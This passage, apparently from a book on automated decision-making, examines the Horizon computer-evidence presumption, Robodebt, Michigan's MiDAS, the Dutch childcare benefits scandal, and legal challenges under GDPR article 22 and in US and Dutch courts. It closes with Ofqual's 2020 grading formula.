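The Post Office was also able to keep trusting its Horizon software because it deliberately avoided finding out whether the software was reliable. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager at the Post Office, wrote an internal report setting out reasons for confidence in Horizon. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any independent review in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions.

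Requiring prosecutors to prove that a computer was reliable would help where people honestly trust it, because somebody would have to look at the error log before trial. It would help less where people are prepared to hide the log. Prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that undermined their case, and the Post Office breached it.

Restoring section 69 might have changed little. Long after its repeal, Fujitsu's employees still signed statements that the computer had been operating properly, in almost the exact words of the old section. Section 69 was also still in force in 1998, when Patricia Owen was found guilty of theft. Her branch in Kent had used Capture, an earlier accounting program that some branches used between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* reports that the consultants Kroll found in 2024 that Capture, too, was probably faulty. In March 2026 the first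 Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

### Reforming the rule

Some critics of the presumption do not want section 69 restored either. Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues (2020), in *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, argue that neither rule describes how software behaves. Section 69 treated whether a computer was operating properly as a yes-or-no question. All sizeable software contains faults, most of which have no effect until a particular combination of events triggers them. An expert can estimate how often a system will fail over a given period, but cannot certify that it is free of error. On this view, courts should ask whether known faults could have produced the particular figure in evidence.

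*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, sets out a two-stage scheme that nine lawyers and computing specialists, including all four of these critics, sent to the Ministry of Justice. A party relying on a computer record would first disclose the system's known errors, its history of changes and the results of its audits. It would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence only if those documents gave reason for concern. A well-run organisation should already have such records, so the first stage need not cost much. In Misra's case, it would have given McLachlan the error log, and he would not have had to guess what was in it.

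The Law Commission's concern about the burden on prosecutors is still valid. Courts deal with huge numbers of driving offences, and few defendants dispute the machine's evidence. If prosecutors had to prove in every case that the device was working properly, some cases would collapse because no witness was available, and others would take longer for no benefit.

The Ministry of Justice opened its review in January 2025 with this problem in mind. It suggested that any new rule should cover evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence merely captured by a device, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. The breathalyser fits poorly in the second group, because it too calculates a result that the driver cannot check. A better reason to exempt it is that a standard device can be tested once for everyone, whereas each accounting system is different.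 *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* adds that police and courts now use AI tools whose outputs are only probabilities, and argues that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for these tools.

The review closed in April 2025. In September 2026 the government's page still listed it only as a closed call for evidence, with a summary of responses to follow "in due course". Meanwhile, members of the House of Lords had tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed requiring prosecutors to show that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her revised version in March addressed the objection about cost by letting courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge, and requiring them to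 be satisfied of its reliability only in other cases.

Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. His party's front bench also supported removing the presumption. But after meeting the minister, Baroness Levitt, he believed that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run cases, without changing the statute. He asked whether the civil rules would change too, since a reform of criminal trials would not help a subpostmaster sued for debt, as Castleton was.

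Baroness Kidron asked how someone harmed by a computer error could make their case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. New rules could address this problem by requiring disclosure at the start, even if the presumption stayed. Chakrabarti accepted the minister's offer of further talks and withdrew the amendment, according to Hansard. The bill has since become law without removing the presumption, which the Post Office asked for in 1995.

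## How did benefit agencies come to treat a calculation as proof?

Benefit agencies can often recover money without going to court, whereas the Post Office needed a court before it could bankrupt Lee Castleton over a false Horizon balance. Once an agency decides it has overpaid someone, it can take the money from their benefit, wages or tax refund, and they have to appeal to stop it. Agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands used this power against very large numbers of people, on evidence that would have looked weak at a trial.

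### From the counter to the system

Officials had been losing their part in such decisions for decades. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change at two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants once had wide discretion, of the kind Lipsky described. They guessed the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When one head of department saw a student arrive by car, he decided the student could pay for his own education.

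The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Standard letters required standard categories of decision, which in turn required standard questions. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this a *screen-level bureaucracy*. After a 1986 law set out the assessment in detail, staff only typed in the forms and the computer decided. Students could have a person look at their case only by lodging a formal objection. From about 1996 the agency began to turn into a *system-level bureaucracy*, in which students enter their own data and other agencies' computers supply the rest. The remaining staff maintain the system or deal with questions and complaints.

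Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, a camera recorded the number plate, a central computer sent out a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer affected the fine. At first, the notice did not give the collection agency's telephone number.

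Bovens and Zouridis thought that automation had nearly perfected the application of the law, because officials' prejudices could no longer affect the result. They also saw that the officials' discretion had passed to the software's designers, who had to decide what vague terms in the law meant. In one case, a Dutch court rejected the designers' reading of the rules on students' travel costs. But in calling the law's application nearly perfect, Bovens and Zouridis assumed that the software would follow the law. In Australia it did not, and government lawyers had said before it started that it would not.

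### A computer for the funders

Agencies also had reasons to computerise that had little to do with deciding cases well. In 1974 the American computer scientist Rob Kling visited "Riverville", his name for an industrial town of 170,000 people with about 150 welfare agencies. The town had a much-publicised system for tracking clients between agencies so that nobody would get lost. In *Automating a service bureaucracy*, Kling (1977) found that the state welfare department, which received about a fifth of the referrals from the town's neighbourhood centres, did not take part. He found no record of how well services had worked before the system, and no target for how much they should improve.

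The mayor did get workload figures from the city's automated records. These figures included rats killed, which were counted the same way as clients served. The city's extermination programme had killed so few rats for its money that the mayor compared the cost unfavourably with that of steak.

In *Automated welfare client-tracking and service integration* (1978), Kling concluded that the client-tracking system had done more to make the agencies attractive to their funders than to make them efficient. He also warned that ambitious projects usually fall short of their publicity. Although he studied only one town at one point in time, his finding helps explain why an agency might keep a system that does little for its clients. In Australia, the funder was the Cabinet, which wanted savings.

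### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Department of Human Services paid benefits to people on low incomes, who had to report what they earned each fortnight. The department could compare these reports with the yearly earnings figures that employers gave the tax office. In 2015 it began to use the comparison to raise debts automatically, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. If the two figures differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's figure evenly over the period of employment, which was often the whole year.

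Suppose Dana earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She earns nothing in the other 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit of $500 in each. Under a simplified income test, she can earn up to $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above that. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

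| Dana's fortnights on benefit | Earnings | Benefit due | Benefit paid | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| What averaging records | $1,000 | $50 | $500 | $450 |

The reduction in the second row is

0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450

Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of $5,850, although Dana reported her income correctly and received what she was due. The department routinely added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the debt to $6,435. The averaged figures would also entitle her to $50 for each fortnight she worked, but she did not claim benefits then, so that amount does not reduce the false debt.

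Averaging is accurate for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people usually claim benefits after their income has fallen, and many have irregular work. In official data from 2014, about 53 per cent of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to an article on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy whose author also wrote a study for the later inquiry.

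Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined a person's file, spoke to her and, if necessary, used their legal powers to get information from her employer. They sometimes averaged her income, often with her agreement that the result was about right. They reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies for each tax year. Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from its first three tax years alone, and its predicted savings depended on doing nearly everything online with as few staff as possible. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the department was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week by Christmas 2016.

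Recipients now had to prove the average wrong. According to the official inquiry's report, reproduced in part in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, they had to document earnings from as long as five years before, though nobody had warned them to keep payslips. In January 2017, a department employee told a journalist that managers did not let staff check the automated result against evidence recipients had already sent in. If recipients did not pay, the department could take part of their benefits, seize their tax refunds or stop them from leaving the country.

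Some people appealed, and in several cases in 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The department could have asked for a second review in the tribunal's General Division, which published its decisions, but it did not. It accepted his rulings for the people who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish first-level decisions such as Carney's, so people who appealed later could not find them.

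### Robodebt's legal warnings

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy, and its lawyers advised in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ reports. In January 2015 a brief to the human services minister, Marise Payne, said that the law might have to change. But the proposal that went to the Cabinet's spending committee in March did not mention averaging and said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. An early pilot then suggested that about 60 per cent of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably wrong because they were based on averages, but managers went ahead with the plan.

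The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017 after heavy public criticism. Officials misled his office about the legal advice, and his report in April found that the scheme complied with the law. The investigation could have ended Robodebt, but it gave the government an independent report to cite in its defence. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, did not say that aspects of the averaging were unlawful until September 2019. That November, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averages.

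The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, found that the scheme was inaccurate and unlawful. Holmes referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) cleared four and found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officers while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

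The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action, and people received about A$112 million from that settlement in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026.

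The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered for a share of the settlement, which works out at an average of about A$3,800 each. People who had not registered by 6 March 2026 get nothing, although the department had raised debts against people without requiring any application from them. The lawyers administering the settlement expect to begin payments before the end of 2026.

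### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan made the same mistake with quarterly wages, and accused people of fraud as well as overpayment. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency was short of money after the 2008 recession. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and that the state auditor had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect fraud penalties. In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, a program costing about $47 million, to decide fraud cases, including claims up to six years old.

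People claimed unemployment benefit by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, is laid off, and claims $300 a week for the remaining eight. Her $6,500 in wages, spread over 13 weeks, comes to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked in all eight weeks for which she reported no earnings. The agency could demand back the $2,400 in benefit and add a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $12,000.

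Fraud also requires intent, which no wage record can show. Claimants who later sued the software contractors and state officials, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, described how MiDAS determined intent. The program sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using when her benefits ended. If she did not reply within ten days, it found that she had committed fraud, even if she had never read the questionnaire.

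According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Many learned of the fraud finding when the agency began taking their wages. Bridge Michigan reported that one worker, Jason Doss, had lost more than $14,000 from his pay by February 2017. The agency said he still owed nearly $70,000, almost all of it penalties and interest. Carr reports that when people did get a hearing, their lawyers found that the agency could offer no evidence for its accusations.

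Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and then reviewed its earlier findings. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the figures for cases in which staff were partly involved. The error rate for fully automatic cases comes from the agency's first review, which Bridge Michigan and other outlets reported.

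| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed by May 2017 | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | more than 20,000 | about 93% |
| MiDAS with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The reversal rates do not measure how many people were innocent. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Reviewers reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often would not. Some of these people may have worked while claiming. But the agency had accused them of fraud without the evidence it needed, and after the review its failure to get the weekly figures no longer counted against them. Carr's figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused is too high because it counts everyone whose case the agency was reviewing.

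A federal lawsuit ended in February 2017 with an agreement to reform the agency's fraud procedures. A union newspaper, Michigan Building Trades, later reported that the agency would refund $20.8 million. Compensation for the harm took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others had sued in 2015, and the state argued for years that they could not claim damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them in 2022, and a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered only about 3,000 people, because it excluded anyone whose money the agency had first seized before 9 March 2015. The state has hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS, and the new system was originally due in 2025.

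### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration accused parents of fraud based on a risk score and, often, very small mistakes. It paid working parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and settled the exact amount after the year ended. In 2013 the press exposed a gang that had claimed Dutch benefits for people brought from Bulgaria, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

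Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the risk classification model that the Dutch tax administration used from 2013. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a risk score. Not being a Dutch citizen raised an applicant's score, which Amnesty called racial profiling. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the administration €2.75 million in 2021.

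The model sent the applications with the highest scores to an official rather than ruling on fraud itself, as MiDAS did. But the official did not learn why a score was high and so had no particular point to check. The administration often stopped a family's payments while it investigated. Parents had to prove their entitlement with contracts, invoices and bank statements, without knowing what the official doubted. The administration's letters frequently did not say which document was missing.

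As officials and judges then read the law, a small gap in the paperwork could cost a parent her whole childcare allowance. Suppose her childcare costs €12,000 a year. The allowance covers 90 per cent, or €10,800, and she should pay the other €1,200 herself, but she can document only €900 of that. Her documented costs are therefore €11,700, which would entitle her to €10,530. A proportionate rule would make her repay the difference of €270. The administration reclaimed the full €10,800, forty times as much.

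It could also refuse a payment plan to parents it labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and it then demanded the full amount at once. Families lost savings, homes and jobs.

Parents could appeal, but for years they generally lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law gave the administration no choice but to reclaim the whole allowance. An official who thought the result absurd could cite the court's rulings, and the judges cited the statute. The court changed its position only in October 2019, when it ruled that the administration could take account of what a parent had actually paid. In 2021, after reviewing its own decisions, it accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

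A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and tax officials, but also the courts and Parliament, which had passed the law without a hardship clause. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), warned that the same thing could happen again.

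The government promised each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their further losses. Ministers also plan to pay childcare providers directly, so that parents would no longer receive an advance they might have to repay. By 2025, the start had slipped to 2029.

### Software, law and savings targets

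A clerk could have made the mistake at the centre of Robodebt by hand, and Australian officials had long averaged incomes that way on a small scale. The legal basis would have been just as weak without software, but software increased the number of people affected. At 20,000 reviews a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 discrepancies in the first stage of the scheme.

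Automation also gave agencies less reason to avoid false accusations. When an officer had to spend hours on each case, an agency had good reason to pick the cases in which someone probably did owe money. With software, it could accuse another person at almost no expense, while she might need days to find old payslips. Some people would pay a false debt to be rid of it, and the agency would count the payment as a saving. This seems the strongest argument for assigning the software much of the blame.

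Michigan's reversal rates give a rough idea of how much staff involvement mattered. The agency reversed a far larger share of the findings that MiDAS made alone than of those that involved staff, so staff may have prevented many wrong accusations. The comparison is imperfect because MiDAS may have decided different kinds of cases alone, and the two rates come from separate reviews. Nearly half of the findings that involved staff also failed, mostly because the agency had averaged the wages, and caseworkers could do little to prevent these errors while they had to treat an average as evidence.

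The Dutch model probably had little effect on the size of the debts, because the all-or-nothing rule came from the law and those who interpreted it. It had more effect on who suffered, because it directed checks towards people without Dutch citizenship. But officials also chose some targets themselves. They searched the records for applicants of particular nationalities after suspecting a few of fraud. In 2014, without using a risk score, they stopped payments to around 300 families because they distrusted the Eindhoven childcare agency the families used.

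The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that automated welfare systems continue an old policy of treating the poor as suspects. One of her cases is Indiana, which hired IBM and other companies in 2006 to run its welfare applications. Call centres and scanned documents replaced caseworkers who had known their clients. If a form was missing or the centre had misfiled it, the system recorded a "failure to cooperate" and the applicant lost her claim. The state denied more than a million applications in three years, 54 per cent more than in the three years before. Omega Young, who missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, lost her health coverage and won her appeal the day after she died.

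Indiana's system produced much the same result without averaging incomes or scoring anyone's risk, because it too counted a claimant's failure to respond against them. This supports Eubanks's view that the software mattered less than the policy behind it. She is less convincing when she suggests that the policy explains nearly everything. Michigan and Australia had long been suspicious of claimants, but they could not accuse tens of thousands of them in a few months until they automated the process.

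Savings targets help explain why managers did not stop when the errors became obvious. The Dutch administration's anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to pay for itself. In Australia, managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) notes that evidence before the Royal Commission showed that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite what ministers had said. An accurate method could not have produced the savings the government had already budgeted for. Robodebt's managers could act on the averages without believing in them, and some had read legal advice that using them was unlawful.

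Bovens and Zouridis had already proposed in 2002 that agencies publish their decision rules online and let people raise circumstances that the software could not take into account. The Netherlands added a hardship clause to its benefits law in 2020, after parents had been harmed. In 2023 the Australian Royal Commission recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that a public body audit automated decisions. Publication would have helped Dana, because anyone who saw the rule could have worked out how it treated a person who had worked for half the year. It would have helped Dutch parents less, because the judges in their cases already knew the all-or-nothing rule and applied it.

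## How have people taken decisions back from automated systems?

Dana could have shown by hand that a published averaging rule was wrong, but someone would still have had to make the Australian government stop using it. People have forced organisations to give up automated systems by protesting, changing the law and going to court. Some of these efforts took years, and some of the best-known protests did not stop the systems.

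### Punched cards at Berkeley

In the 1960s students at the University of California, Berkeley, registered for classes on punched cards, which a machine read from the pattern of holes. Lubar (1992), in *Do Not Fold, Spindle or Mutilate*, explains how these cards came to stand for everything people disliked about computerised administration. Offices had used them internally for decades. From the 1930s, and above all in the 1950s, governments and companies also sent them to the public as cheques and bills. A creased card could jam the machine, so organisations printed warnings on the cards, which became famous as "Do not fold, spindle, or mutilate". (A spindle was a spike on which clerks filed papers.)

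The Free Speech Movement began at Berkeley in late 1964, when the university stopped students from raising money for political causes on campus. Its members also attacked the university as an impersonal machine. One student wore a sign asking people not to bend, fold, spindle or mutilate him. Others punched "FSM" and "STRIKE" into blank cards and wore them as name tags. Somebody fed obscenities into the computer that printed the class lists. Some students burned their registration cards, as others burned their draft cards to protest the Vietnam War.

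The university relaxed its rules on political activity but kept the punched cards. The students had objected to being treated as numbers, but they seldom claimed that the machine had decided a particular case wrongly, so the university had no decision to reverse. Lubar adds that technical pranks like these rarely threaten a system, because the pranksters mostly want to show that they can work the machines too.

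Lubar describes a more serious reaction against censuses and official records in Germany and the Netherlands, where people had lived under Nazi rule. It was aimed at the power of the state, and it also achieved more. So many Dutch people resisted the 1971 census that the government called off the next one, and in 1983 Germany's Constitutional Court halted a census that campaigners were planning to boycott. Both campaigns threatened to withhold information that the state needed. The Berkeley students had less bargaining power, since a student who refused to hand in her card mainly risked her own place in class.

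### A legal right to a human decision

Similar fears led the French Parliament to pass a data protection law in January 1978. Four years earlier, the newspaper *Le Monde* had caused an outcry by revealing a government plan, known as SAFARI, to link official files on each citizen through a single identity number. Article 2 of the law barred courts from basing any decision that involved judging human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for such a decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and challenge the information and reasoning behind an automated result used against them.

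The European Union adopted a version of the French rule in article 15 of its 1995 data protection directive. The European Commission had warned in 1992 that a computer's result can look so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abandons his own responsibility. Article 15 did little to prevent this deference because it covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An organisation could avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

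Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, kept the word "solely". It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

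The United States has no general right of this kind. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) traces the difference to two views of automation. European lawmakers saw it as a threat to human dignity, while American law encouraged full automation because computers seemed fair and objective. The history of credit scoring fits this account, since the Federal Reserve officially recognized statistical scorecards in Regulation B. But Congress did set a limit on automation in 1988, when it required federal agencies to independently verify the results of a computer match before cutting anyone's benefits. Robodebt would not have met that requirement.

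Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision by the state. He argues that there are better ways to deal with inaccurate or poorly reasoned decisions, and that people might have a stronger claim to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one whose predictions match how often things happen. This is a serious objection, because formulas have often predicted better than experts. But even a well-calibrated system will be wrong about some people, and they need someone with the power to correct it. Calibration also wouldn't have helped Dana, because Robodebt mistakenly treated an average as a fact about her.

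### When a score counts as a decision

A German woman known in court as OQ tested the scope of article 22 after a lender refused her a loan. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the facts it had used and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lenders chose whom to lend to. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

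The German judges saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone were treated as making a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused loans to consumers with low scores in almost all cases. A score that lenders rely on this heavily is legally a decision, even if a loan officer signs the letter.

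The ruling made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless an exception in article 22 applied, and the prohibition applied without individuals having to invoke it. The ruling left the German court to decide whether national law provided an exception. That court had serious doubts, because the German statute regulated how companies used scores but not how SCHUFA produced them.

The test also depends on evidence that applicants do not have. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but did not generally treat it as decisive on its own. A rejected applicant could hardly disprove this from her own case, because she would need the lender's records on many other people to show how often it lent to people with scores like hers.

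### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she could not have learned from it why the operator turned her down.

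*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of the ruling, explains that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. A suitable explanation could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. For example, Anna, the applicant who scored 90 against a cutoff of 95, could learn that two years at her address would have raised her total to 110.

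If the company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure available to him when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

### Changes to article 22

Britain kept article 22 when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The government was already considering its own approach when the law firm HSF Kramer (2021) advised technology companies to plan for a possible divergence from Europe. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in early 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person affected and let her comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health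 or ethnicity. The act also treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation cannot avoid the rules simply by having a clerk approve every decision.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU technology law. The new text would list the circumstances in which fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the principle that such decisions are prohibited, with limited exceptions.

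National governments seem to have been less keen on the change. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text circulating in the Council, where those governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* covers several amendments to the GDPR but mentions none to article 22, which suggests the change stayed out. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until the two sides pass a new law, the existing article 22 applies.

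### Three systems that courts stopped

Rights against automated decisions help most when someone can use them to stop a whole system. The table compares three systems that judges stopped with one that a government withdrew under public pressure.

| System | Who challenged it | Main objection | Time from first use to decisive ruling or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care budgets in Idaho | Disabled adults, with a civil liberties group | The budgets were unreliable and unexplained | About five years |
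| Teacher scores in Houston | Seven teachers and their union | Teachers could not check their scores | Five or six years |
| SyRI, a Dutch fraud-risk system | Civil rights groups and a trade union | It invaded privacy without enough safeguards | About five years |
| Exam grades in England | Pupils, families and schools | Grades depended on a school's earlier results | Four days |

In Idaho, about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities relied on budgets from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to pay for care outside institutions. Many of these budgets fell sharply in 2011. State officials said a formula had set the amounts, and at first called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and obtained the formula and the data behind it. The state had thrown away about two-thirds of the records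 it had meant to use, because they were incomplete or contained errors.

In 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill ruled that the state had violated *due process*, the constitutional requirement that governments follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property. Property here includes benefits a person is entitled to. The state then agreed to develop a new method. The claimants had needed a court order, experts who could examine the formula, and lawyers who would work on the case for years without charging them.

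Teachers in Houston challenged their school district's use of automated scores in court, and did not have to show that the scores were wrong. The district scored each teacher by comparing her pupils' progress in tests with that of similar pupils across the state, and used the scores in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated them and kept its method secret. During the lawsuit, SAS let the teachers' expert see some of the program under tight restrictions, but he could not reproduce a score. The district would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because any correction required a new analysis that could change every other teacher's score.

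In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith rejected the argument that the Houston school district's teacher scores were too inaccurate to use, ruling that the district could rationally rely on an imperfect measure. But he let the due process claim go to trial, because teachers facing dismissal had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district settled that autumn and promised not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. Secrecy usually protects a system by keeping outsiders from finding its errors, but in Houston it became the main argument against the system, because the district could not show that it had given the teachers a fair procedure.

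Loomis had made a similar argument about COMPAS a year earlier and lost. His judge could cite other reasons for the sentence, whereas the Houston district had openly made the scores grounds for dismissal. Due process also binds only public bodies, so American borrowers cannot use it to challenge a private lender's scorecard.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system, violated the right to private life. SyRI combined government records on matters such as work, housing, taxes and benefits to pick out people whom officials might investigate for fraud. Officials used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell residents that it had flagged them. The claimants did not need to find anyone the system had wrongly accused, because Dutch law lets organisations sue on behalf of the public and lets courts set aside an act of Parliament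 that conflicts with a human rights treaty.

The government had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection, much as lenders had once refused to publish the points on their scorecards. The judges therefore could not check the government's account of how SyRI worked. They counted this lack of transparency against the legislation, and the government did not appeal.

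Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that people should ask whether anyone is entitled to hold a particular power over others before asking whether they use it fairly or accurately. They think some automated systems should be abolished rather than improved. None of the three courts went that far. Each objected to how a government had built or used its system, so the government could try again with better data, fuller disclosure or a new statute. In 2024 the Dutch Parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that allows authorities to combine and analyse personal data in joint investigations.

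### How a school's past limited a pupil's grade

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have received and to rank the pupils in every subject. Teachers' estimates tend to be generous, and Ofqual wanted results to stay in line with earlier years. For larger classes it therefore used only the ranking and worked out how many of each grade the school should get. In simplified form, the calculation for A-levels, the exams taken at about 18, was

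share of pupils given a grade = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade in the previous three years. *q* is the share of this year's pupils who would be expected to get it given their earlier exam results, and *p* is the equivalent share for the previous pupils. Ofqual estimated both from national data. *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

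Suppose that 25 pupils at a school take chemistry, and Ofqual has earlier results for all of them, so *r* is 1. Ella is the best chemist, and her teachers expect her to get an A*, the top grade. No chemistry pupil at the school has had one for three years, although the national data suggest that 4 per cent should have. If this year's class is about as strong as the earlier ones, the share of A* grades is

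0 + 1 × (4% − 4%) = 0

Ella cannot get an A*, whatever she has achieved. If the class has stronger earlier results and its expected share of A*s rises to 8 per cent, the school gets 4 per cent. That is one A* among 25 pupils, and Ella gets it. Her own earlier results are one of 25 sets in that estimate, so she can do little to change it. At the other end of the ranking, a pupil could fail because somebody at the school usually failed in previous years. Luminate's *The Data Delusion*, an essay written during the pandemic, argues that other people's data now affect us more than data about ourselves. Ella's grade is an unusually clear example, since most of the data came from pupils who had already left.

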